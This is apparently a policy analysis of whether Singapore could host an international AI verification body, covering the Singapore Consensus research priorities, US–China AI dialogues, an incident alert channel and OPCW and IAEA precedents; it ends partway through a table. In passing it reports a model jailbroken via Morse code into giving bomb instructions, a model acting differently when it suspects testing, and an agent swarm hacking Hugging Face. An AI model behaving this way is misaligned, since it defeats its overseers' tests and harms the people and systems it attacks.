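More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. Some worked for the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Others came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, or from the government AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of the meeting, lists the contributors' employers but notes that everyone took part in an individual capacity. No US federal agency or Chinese ministry is on the list.

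A committee of eight prepared the first draft. Three members worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua, two at the Canadian institute Mila and one in Singapore. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas from companies and institutes. All participants then received the draft, and the committee revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion at the conference.

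This is a sensible way to find out what experts agree on. It was much easier than negotiating a treaty, because nobody had to give anything up and the text could record disagreements that the participants couldn't settle. For example, it notes that some experts think it implausible that people will lose control of advanced AI within several years, while others think it likely. The text also leaves out AI policy.

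Singapore helped to write the Consensus as well as hosting the meeting. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that oversees digital industries, supplied two of the five people who coordinated the writing. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from the agency later called the Consensus a "living document" and presented it as a shared research plan for Southeast Asia as well as the world. Singapore is unlikely to upset anyone by helping to write a list of research topics, but it could if its officials helped to write a finding that China or the United States had broken an agreement.

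### Three research areas

The Consensus divides the research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. Song and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests are poor. One AI system gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. They want more precise and repeatable measurements, and secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without being able to steal it.

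Development covers building a system that behaves as intended. Researchers have to specify the behaviour they want, design a system that meets the specification, and check that it does. Control covers what happens after release, including monitoring, off-switches and responses to accidents. It also includes tracking the location of all AI chips, whether or not their owners got them legally.

The authors argue that rivals can cooperate on some of this work because it gives neither side much of an advantage. Their analogy is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. They caution that a company may want to warn its competitors if it finds that a new model could help criminals worldwide, but the methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share.

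### Two meanings of verification

Much of the Consensus's material on verification is about engineering. Its glossary defines the term as showing that a system meets its specification, or "did I build the system right?" A company can do this with its own product and has no reason to deceive itself, whereas treaty inspectors have to assume that the other side may be hiding something.

Song and colleagues mention treaty verification briefly, in a passage on mechanisms built into chips. These mechanisms could show who is running what on the hardware, where, and how much of it, and could block a job that fails an authentication check. Song and colleagues write that they could help with "verifying compliance, even for international agreements and across borders". They say the main obstacle is the engineering needed to build and install the mechanisms. Because policy was out of scope, they do not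 discuss who would read the results or where those people would work.

Ideally, a secure test would be double-blind, so that the tester could not copy the model's weights and the developer could not find out which tests the tester ran. This would ease the secrecy problem that Scher and Thiergart identified. Song and colleagues think such infrastructure is possible, but nobody has settled how much access each kind of test needs.

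### The May 2026 exchange

The second conference, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, took place on 18 and 19 May 2026 and again drew more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from the Chinese companies Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In 2025, the Chinese contributors had come mainly from universities and research institutes.

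The steering committee had grown to 14 members, five of them from Chinese organisations and four from American ones. IMDA officials worked in the secretariat alongside staff from Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, and the Future of Life Institute, which is American. The list of participants still included no US federal agency, and the closest it came to a Chinese ministry was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry.

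The new text adds a fourth research area, societal resilience, because misuse and accidents had risen despite efforts to prevent harm. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, systems that can take actions on their own. For instance, agents should have no more access than their task requires, and people should be able to interrupt them. The companion report compares the rules on each principle in several places, including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

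Verification in the treaty sense is more prominent than it was a year earlier. Bengio and colleagues list five directions that matter in every area, including hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they are keeping commitments without revealing trade secrets. They also describe a growing problem with testing. Apollo Research could not treat an Anthropic model's good behaviour as reliable evidence because its output so often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Any testing laboratory would have this problem, including one in Singapore.

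Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, welcomed offers to fund the projects chosen as priorities in her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026). She also said the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local research group, to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva.

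### What Singapore has asked for

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the country's most ambitious statement on AI institutions to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026. He urged governments to consider every option, and one of those he named was a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026). A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions, like the UN's convention on climate change. The report's headline, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, is stronger than his wording, since he asked states only to explore the idea and did not put forward a text.

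He was similarly careful about a new organisation. "We may also need an international institution", he said, to perform for AI some of the functions of existing bodies such as the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which helps countries' communications networks work together. The function he mentioned was setting common technical standards, which both bodies do, rather than inspecting for cheating, which the IAEA does but the ITU does not.

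Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing of AI systems before they go into use and for ways to intervene when they misbehave. He did not want a pause, saying it was too late for one given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. Singapore had just joined the 21-country call for control of frontier AI.

Other ministers have made more practical requests. In February 2026 Teo told a UN panel that governments needed standard ways of evaluating AI that would work under different countries' rules (*Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, 2026). On 24 September, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, her deputy, Tan Kiat How, spoke at a Singapore forum on ties with China. He called for enough agreement on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting "so that competition does not become recklessness" (Lee, *Countries can find common ground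 on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

None of these ministers offered to host a verification body, and Garekar's account of the UN speech mentions no such offer. In May, Teo called it an honour to host the scientists' dialogue and said Singapore could contribute to areas such as governance, cybersecurity and testing AI in a real city. Tan came closest to a sales pitch, though he was talking about commerce. He drew a comparison with Singapore's success as a financial centre, arguing that firms from many countries trust the city enough to do business there and that AI companies could do the same.

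Singapore may be waiting to be asked. It didn't volunteer to host the Trump–Kim summit either, by Balakrishnan's account, and it paid for an INTERPOL building once INTERPOL was looking for one. It would also be premature to offer to host an organisation that nobody has agreed to create. China has been more forward, and launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026.

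### Where the two governments have talked

The table lists the main official US–China contacts on AI since 2024.

| Date | Place | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | White House and State Department officials; Chinese foreign ministry officials | First official dialogue, which later lapsed |
| November 2024 | Lima | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
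| May 2026 | Beijing | Donald Trump and Xi | Agreement to hold a government dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Dialogue established; US proposal for incident alerts |
| Late September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Agreement on an incident channel and a further exchange |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

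The two governments used only one of these cities, Geneva, as neutral ground for talks specifically about AI. They met in Lima because both leaders were there for an APEC summit.

The Geneva talks went badly, but the location had little to do with it. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes the channel as staffed by generalists on both sides. It argues that the channel did not survive the change of US administration mainly because the agencies that understood frontier models were not running it.

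Talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue. They arranged to hold it outside Singapore, although researchers from both countries were discussing AI safety there that day, the second of their exchange.

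Bessent and He met in New York at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as part of wider consultations on economics and trade. This may partly explain the location, since the officials had much other business and were preparing for Xi's visit to Washington a few days later. The two men were closer in rank than the delegations in Geneva, though neither is an AI specialist.

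In Washington, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The two governments agreed on the dialogue but announced it under different names. The White House, which has adopted Trump's term for AI, called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use the term. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). One government said the next exchange was due "by November", and the other said "in November".

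Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he announced the agreement on military decisions after the meeting. The agreement covers more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but would be very hard to verify, because an officer who approves a thousand targets suggested by a computer, at a few seconds each, is arguably "involved" in every decision. It is unclear whether the dialogue also included a separate session in November.

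At the APEC meeting, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### The incident channel

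The channel is meant to let each government warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own AI models. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar swarm got into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing would see an attack from American servers and might think the US government had ordered it. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened and how to stop it.

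Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two sides could set up an AI alert channel before they trust each other, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities. He thinks it would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. In mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would warrant an alert.

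The record of earlier hotlines is discouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Beijing–Taipei hotline set up after the Ma–Xi meeting also soon failed. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, considers the AI channel an achievable confidence-building measure but doubts that the governments will use it effectively. He also notes that it excludes private companies, which run most of the models.

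An alert channel also falls well short of verification. Each side decides what to report, as ReCAAP's members do with piracy, and the other side has no right to check the explanation or look for unreported incidents. The channel doesn't need a third country either, because two offices with secure equipment and round-the-clock staff would be enough.

### Whether the two governments need Singapore

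The case for Singapore is that it brings together people who would otherwise find it hard to meet. The international network of AI safety institutes does not include China. Singapore takes part in the network's joint tests, according to Teo, and staff from some of those institutes met Chinese researchers at the Singapore conferences. Engineers from Anthropic and Huawei would probably find it awkward to visit each other's offices, but a public conference in a third country is easy to explain to an employer. Defence ministers find the Shangri-La Dialogue convenient for much the same reason.

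Singapore is unlikely to be the only place the researchers can meet, because American and Chinese authors have written papers together, including the one by Shih, Song and colleagues on verification. The governments did not send most of the attendees, so their attendance is weak evidence that either government would send its own experts. On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their output, which China denied. If American companies still attend a third exchange with Alibaba present, that will be better evidence that Singapore can bring the two sides together than either of the first two exchanges.

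The other reading is that the two governments meet directly and do not need Singapore. The record since May 2026 strongly supports this, because all four meetings took place in China or the United States. Leaders like to host each other at home, and AI was one item on an agenda that also included trade and Taiwan. Moving the AI talks to Singapore would have taken them away from the people who could make decisions. Officials may still have met quietly in Singapore, since they do not announce every meeting on the sidelines of a conference.

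These two readings are compatible because the researchers and the officials do different jobs. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" inside both governments, where the people who can test frontier models are not the people with the power to make decisions. The same gap separates the two sets of meetings. The researchers in Singapore could explain double-blind testing but could not commit their governments to it. Bessent and He had the authority to make commitments, though they would need others to work out the tests.

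Asia Society expects that in a year or two the dialogue could include regular channels between the two countries' technical bodies. Singapore's experience would be most useful in these channels, because it knows many of the specialists and has twice helped Americans and Chinese produce a common text on testing. If the specialists instead took turns visiting each other's countries, one team would always have to carry its laptops and test results through its rival's airport.

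Demand for neutral ground will depend heavily on relations between Washington and Beijing. Lee Kuan Yew saw that direct contact between China and Taiwan would make Singapore's help unnecessary, and the four meetings of 2026 fit that pattern. When relations are very bad, as in 2023, the two sides may refuse to meet even when they are in the same hotel. Singapore is most useful in between, when both governments want to talk but neither wants to be seen travelling to the other. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already call the present détente fragile, citing new US curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal. If the détente breaks down and the technical talks need a new venue, Singapore will have to compete with Geneva, which the two governments chose last time.

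## Singapore's ties to the United States and China, and whether a host must be neutral

Switzerland has been neutral since 1815, which gives Geneva an advantage over Singapore as a host. Singapore belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, but its armed forces work far more closely with the United States than with China. It has also signed two American-led declarations on the AI supply chain. However, verification bodies have worked well in countries that took sides, so these ties alone don't disqualify Singapore.

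### What Singapore has signed with the United States

In November 1990, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew signed a memorandum with the US vice-president, Dan Quayle, that let American forces use Singapore's air and naval bases. The United States was about to lose its large bases in the Philippines, and in 1992 it moved the command that supplies its ships in the region to Singapore. Singapore later built a pier at Changi that can take an aircraft carrier. In September 2019, Trump and Lee Hsien Loong extended the memorandum to 2035.

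Singapore is not a treaty ally of the United States. Neither country has promised to defend the other, and in 2003 Singapore declined the title of "major non-NATO ally". *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) calls Singapore a longtime US security ally. That description is legally wrong but understandable, because Singapore buys American fighter jets and trains its pilots in the United States. Chinese officials would probably worry less about the legal label than about whether a military with such close American ties could keep an inspectorate's secrets from the United States.

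The technology ties are newer. On 12 December 2025, Singapore signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and chip supply chains. The other signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Britain, according to an event notice from the Hudson Institute (2026), an American think tank. In *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025), Ruben Durante, an economist in Singapore, said that Washington wanted a "trusted node" with good governance, logistics and data centres. Singapore also makes about a tenth of the world's chips, though most are not the advanced kind that AI needs.

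Singapore's government plays down the commitment. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told Parliament in January that the declaration was non-binding and that the founding summit had discussed opportunities for companies in fields such as manufacturing and AI infrastructure. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, also describes it as a declaration of intent that adds no new chip policies. But the text does lean towards enforcement. In the copy on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories stress "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies from undue access.

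Pax Silica has since grown quickly. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and mentions criticism that the grouping is unfocused and centred on the United States. We can therefore infer less about a country from its membership than we could in December 2025.

The San Francisco Declaration is more informative, because only ten governments signed it. They signed it on 15 November 2026 at a retreat held by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories undertake to identify and protect sensitive technology, including materials and know-how, that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage. They also undertake to identify and protect infrastructure such as ports, energy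 networks and digital platforms, to prevent hostile control and unauthorised exposure of data. They call themselves "aligned partners" and propose five working groups, including one on supply-chain security hubs.

The day after Singapore signed, the US government announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. The rule followed reports about Megaspeed, a cloud computing firm headquartered in Singapore that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies this. Singapore's government replied that it did not "condone" companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

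Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then said that his government could help American officials check how companies in Singapore use advanced chips. On 1 December, Helberg said he was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on the new rules and wanted it to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). The United States had also just put Singapore on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk of chips reaching China. Washington evidently sees Singapore both as a close partner and as a place where chips get past its controls, and the two views create different problems for a verification laboratory.

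### What Singapore has with China

Singapore established diplomatic relations with Beijing in October 1990, six weeks before Lee signed the memorandum with Quayle. A free trade agreement with China has been in force since 2009. China has been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013, although American companies are the largest foreign investors there.

Singapore and China signed an agreement on defence exchanges in 2008 and expanded it in October 2019, less than a month after Singapore renewed its memorandum with the United States. Their armies and navies hold joint exercises, and their defence ministers meet regularly. But China has nothing like the American use of Singapore's bases, and Singapore doesn't rely on Chinese weapons, so the two relationships are less balanced than a count of agreements would suggest.

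Beijing did not visibly punish Singapore for joining Pax Silica. Premier Li Qiang had made an official visit to Singapore seven weeks before the founding declaration (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Official Visit to Singapore by Premier of the State Council*, 2025). Xi met Wong in Shenzhen on 20 November 2026, five days after the San Francisco Declaration, and Li met Wong in Beijing the next day. The two governments launched talks on upgrading their trade agreement.

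On 23 November, Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang was in Singapore for the annual joint council meetings between China and Singapore, where he offered to expand cooperation in fields including AI (Xinhua, *China to expand cooperation with Singapore in technology, digital economy, AI*, 2026). The councils concluded 29 deals on subjects such as finance, science and public health (Lim, *Singapore, China reach 29 deals at top bilateral forum*, 2026). This is good evidence that China tolerates Singapore's ties to the United States when the subject is trade, but trusting a host with the records of Chinese data centres would be a much larger step.

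As part of these contacts, IMDA, the Singaporean agency that helped to write the Singapore Consensus, has worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology to map their AI governance frameworks onto each other. Companies that operate in both markets can use the map to avoid duplicating compliance work. Singapore has also mapped its testing framework against the one published by the US standards agency (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). Few governments have compared their rules with those of both powers, and a testing body would have to make a similar comparison before its results meant the same thing in Washington and Beijing.

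China has also invited Singapore to join WAICO, which it launched in July. The 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, and their agreement places the headquarters in Shanghai and sets the aim of keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that WAICO had 38 members a month later and describes its guiding idea as "digital sovereignty", each state's right to choose its own path in AI.

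Singapore is in the American grouping but has not joined WAICO, the Chinese one. In a reply to Parliament on 9 September, the digital ministry confirmed the invitation and said the government would consider it alongside its other dealings with China and other international AI initiatives (MDDI, 2026). Singapore does not appear to have accepted or refused since then, and Xinhua's account of Ding's visit does not mention WAICO.

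### Three disputes

China and Singapore had a serious quarrel in November 2016, when Hong Kong customs officers seized nine of Singapore's Terrex armoured vehicles at a container terminal. The vehicles were returning by commercial ship from a training exercise in Taiwan, where Singapore's army has trained since the 1970s because its own territory is small. Hong Kong said the shipping company lacked the necessary permit, and a court there later convicted the company. The Chinese foreign ministry told Singapore to respect the one-China principle and objected to any military exchanges with Taiwan.

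Singapore argued that the vehicles belonged to its government and were immune from seizure anywhere, and it got them back after about two months. Many observers thought Beijing was also punishing it for supporting an international ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea that summer. Singapore did not announce an end to the training, which was some evidence that it could withstand Chinese pressure. The case also shows that equipment in transit can be held at ports the host doesn't control. An AI laboratory that sent its servers through Hong Kong might have them seized too, whatever Singapore had promised.

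In March 2022, Singapore became the only Southeast Asian country to impose sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine. It barred its financial institutions from dealing with four Russian banks and blocked exports that included computers and electronics with military uses. The UN Security Council had been unable to act because Russia had vetoed a resolution. Russia put Singapore on its list of unfriendly countries.

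Singapore has therefore shown that it will restrict a large power's access to technology without waiting for the UN. It also kept hosting Russian officials at the APEC Secretariat, which suggests that it can punish a government and still honour its promises to an international body. But maintaining this position takes some care. About a year into the war, an opposition MP, Sylvia Lim, asked the foreign minister to confirm that the government had never held the United States or NATO partly responsible, since the law minister had said something of the kind. Leader of the Opposition's *Singapore's Position on Russian-Ukraine War One Year On* (2023) records the exchange. If Singapore hosted inspectors, its ministers would have to expect foreign governments to read their remarks just as closely.

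The most recent dispute concerns the two AI groupings. In January 2026 Helberg said that he wasn't interested in a "purity test" for Pax Silica's members, because few friends would pass it. By August, according to Wong and colleagues, Reuters had seen an internal draft of a letter warning partners that they could not join both Pax Silica and WAICO, on the grounds that a country which joins every group really belongs to none. The State Department would not discuss the draft, and it is unclear whether the letter was sent.

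Kazakhstan was an exception to the rule, if the rule exists. It became a founding member of WAICO in July, after The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) had already listed it as a member of Pax Silica. Singapore has more to lose than Kazakhstan if Washington becomes stricter, because much of its economy depends on American technology companies. The draft letter may be one reason Singapore has taken so long to decide on the invitation.

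### Singapore's own account

Singapore's leaders say they act on principle and do not choose sides. Balakrishnan argued in Parliament in 2022 that Singapore sanctioned Russia because a small state could not accept a world in which large countries invade their neighbours. The same reasoning explains why Singapore supported the South China Sea ruling. On this view, Singapore sometimes annoys Moscow or Beijing, and could just as well annoy Washington, because it defends rules that small countries need.

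In September, the digital ministry made a different argument about AI. It said that Singapore joins each initiative for what that initiative offers, so there is little point in comparing Pax Silica directly with WAICO, and that it is the whole relationship with each partner that matters. Its examples included a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China.

Wong added in November that he wanted Singapore to be open to technology from both powers. He gave the example of self-driving vehicles, which two Chinese companies are already testing in Singapore and with which the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. He accepted that some separation might be unavoidable in sensitive, high-end areas. He also doubted that the United States and China would clash, which leaves Singapore room to deal with both (Low, 2026, *Singapore can ‘make a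 good living’ in a multipolar world*).

This account is mostly convincing for trade and diplomacy, but less so for AI verification, which would take place almost entirely in the sensitive, high-end area that Wong set aside. Singapore has agreed to work with the United States to limit access to frontier chips and models. It may have excellent reasons, including protecting its reputation and its own supply of chips, but a Chinese negotiator would care more about the restrictions than the reasons for them.

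### The case against a host in one camp

If inspectors based in Singapore reported an undeclared data centre in China full of American chips, China could answer that Singapore had signed a declaration as an "aligned partner" of the United States and had offered to help American officials check chips on Singaporean territory. It could also suggest that the evidence came from American intelligence and that Singapore had arranged for the inspectors to find it. China would not need to prove any of this if other governments found it plausible enough that China could refuse the next inspection with little consequence.

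Singapore has a reason to favour the United States, which makes the problem worse. Washington can approve or refuse licences for the chips that Singapore's data centres need, and it could delay its decisions after a finding it disliked. Even without a threat, officials in Singapore would know what was at stake whenever the inspectors asked for a visa, a building permit or help with an investigation. China can also put pressure on Singapore, as it did over the Terrex vehicles, but it doesn't supply the technology that the inspectors would be counting.

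The United States could object to Singapore too. If chips have leaked from Singaporean companies to China, some American officials will question sending model weights there. The Chinese objection would still matter, because either government could veto Singapore as the seat for its own reasons.

### How Vienna and The Hague became seats

The best reply is that a verification body is not made up of its host's officials, and that existing bodies have managed without a neutral host. The IAEA also shows that a host's neutrality can be useful even if it is recent. Its first General Conference chose Vienna in October 1957, only two years after foreign troops left Austria. Moscow had made neutrality a condition of ending the occupation, and the Austrian parliament then wrote it into the constitution. Austria had no long record of hosting rival powers, but it was acceptable because the United States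 and the Soviet Union had recently agreed, in effect, that neither would control it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is in The Hague, in the Netherlands, a founding member of NATO. The countries negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention chose the city in 1992, after the Dutch government campaigned for it against rivals including Vienna, and wrote the choice into the treaty. A member that later wanted to move the OPCW would need to get the treaty amended, which is much harder than winning a vote on a lease.

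The decision was easier because the Soviet Union had just collapsed and Russia wanted good relations with the West. Russia would probably not accept a NATO country as host of a new weapons inspectorate today. A body founded in a friendly period can survive a hostile one, but negotiators can't easily create a friendly period, and the US–China détente of 2026 may be too fragile to serve as one.

Still, Russia and China let in OPCW inspectors for more than two decades, even though the organisation is based in The Hague, in a NATO country. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world, and the inspectors confirmed their destruction by 2017. They confirmed the destruction of the last American weapons in 2023. China has received inspectors partly because Japan left chemical weapons there during the Second World War.

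Several protections made this possible. The Netherlands has a headquarters agreement with the OPCW that resembles Austria's with the IAEA. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids OPCW staff to take instructions from any government. A council of 41 member states supervises the staff, and the host has at most one vote on it. A country can reject a proposed inspector in advance, and samples that leave a site go to at least two approved laboratories. To change a result, the Dutch government would have to corrupt people it did not employ or choose.

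These rules protect the OPCW better from its host than from its strongest members. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. More recently, Russia has accused Western countries of using the organisation for political ends, and it lost its seat on the council in 2023. These fights were about votes, staff and investigations, and hardly touched on the organisation's location. This suggests that a great power unhappy with an AI inspectorate would have better targets than its host city.

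### The Russian operation of 2018

Being in The Hague did create a security problem for the OPCW. Four Russian military intelligence officers landed in Amsterdam on 10 April 2018 with diplomatic passports, and a man from the Russian embassy met them at the airport. They hired a car and parked it at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot contained an antenna and other equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network from outside.

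The OPCW was then dealing with two cases that embarrassed Russia: the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, and a suspected chemical attack in Douma by Russia's ally, the Syrian government. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught the four men on 13 April and put them on a plane home the same day because they held diplomatic passports. The Dutch defence minister disclosed the operation in October and showed photographs of the men and their equipment. Russia denied that the men had done anything improper.

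The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland. According to the Dutch, their next target was a laboratory in Spiez that analysed samples for the OPCW. Swiss neutrality did not protect the laboratory, because the Russians wanted its results regardless of where it was. An AI verification laboratory would attract at least as much interest, because it could hold one rival's secrets in a form the other could use immediately.

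The host therefore needs a very capable counter-intelligence service that will act against any country's spies. The Dutch service had a fairly easy choice in 2018, since it was catching an adversary with an ally's help. Singapore would have to be equally ready to act against a Chinese team or an American one. If it relied heavily on American information, it would probably find more Chinese spies than American ones, and Beijing might conclude from the arrests that Singapore was taking the American side.

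Singapore has handled a comparable case more quietly. In July 2025 its national security minister, Shanmugam, announced that the hacking group UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. Shanmugam did not name a country, though private security researchers link the group to China. The Chinese embassy rejected the link. This restraint may make Singapore easier for both powers to accept. The same restraint would be harder to defend if hackers attacked an inspectorate, because its members would want to know which of them was responsible.

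### Why AI is a harder case

The OPCW checks that its members have given up chemical weapons entirely, and the IAEA inspects nuclear material that states have agreed not to use for weapons. Neither the United States nor China intends to give up advanced AI. Each wants to lead in it, and the American chip controls exist partly to keep China behind. A country that helps enforce those controls is helping one side in the competition that the inspectors would monitor.

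A host can evidently enforce one side's technology controls and keep the other side as a member, since earlier hosts have done so. The Netherlands belongs to the Australia Group, an informal group that coordinates export controls on chemicals and equipment useful for chemical weapons. Neither Russia nor China is a member, and many developing countries have called the group discriminatory. In the 1980s the United States pressed neutral Austria to stop traders from passing Western computers to the Soviet bloc. Austria tightened its law, and the Soviet Union did not leave the IAEA over it.

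These precedents weaken the objection but do not remove it. The Australia Group tries to stop the spread of chemical weapons, which nearly every government has renounced, so the Dutch export controls and the OPCW's inspections have the same purpose. Austria's controls covered computers, while the IAEA inspected nuclear material. In Singapore, the controls and the inspections would cover the same chips, and the controls would be aimed at one of the two main parties.

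The American controls could also apply inside the laboratory. Singapore could not waive the new licence rule for the inspectors, whereas Austria never needed Soviet or American permission to let the IAEA buy a microscope. Access to models is also insecure. Wong and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its frontier models to American nationals. The department later lifted the order. A similar order during an inspection could end a Singaporean or Chinese tester's access to the model halfway through the work, and Singapore could not prevent it.

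Inspectors might also have to investigate a company in Singapore. If the accusations against Megaspeed are true, it helped move so many chips into China that any agreement on computing power would have to count them. Singapore's government might gladly help inspectors get Megaspeed's records, since it is already investigating the company, but it would also have its own reputation to protect. The Dutch government rarely has such a direct interest in what the OPCW finds.

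Moving the seat to an older diplomatic city would not solve all of this. The National's list of Pax Silica members includes the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips and restricts their sale to China, so for AI The Hague has the same difficulty as Singapore. Vienna has some of that difficulty, because Austria belongs to the European Union, which is also on the list. Switzerland is not on the list and looks more neutral. Kazakhstan, which already hosts an IAEA reserve of nuclear fuel, belongs to both groupings but is not known for AI laboratories.

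If the two powers wanted Singapore as the seat, they could reduce the problem in the agreement itself. They could name the city in the text, as the chemical weapons treaty names The Hague. Washington could grant the inspectorate a standing licence for chips and promise not to cut off a model during a test. Singapore could assign different staff to work with American export officials and with the inspectors, bar the two groups from exchanging files, and let Chinese officials examine the arrangement. Joining WAICO would help much less, because China would object to Washington's control over the laboratory's chips, and a second membership would not change that.

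## Which verification and testing tasks could be done in Singapore

Singapore's closeness to the United States matters more for some verification tasks than for others. China would need much less trust in Singapore to file chip inventories there than to send it a Chinese company's best model.

No published proposal appears to name Singapore for any of these tasks, though some call for a neutral country without choosing one. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that a neutral state might be one of the best places for a data centre that checks both rivals' work, because each would fear theft or tampering if it were on the other's territory. Scher and Thiergart also mention new construction in a neutral country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written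 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and its article on the treaty's technical body names no city. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, asks as a business question whether Singapore can become Asia's neutral AI hub.

The tasks differ in what has to be on the site, what could leak from it, and whom the host has to let in.

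| Task | What must be there | Main secrets | Who must be able to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
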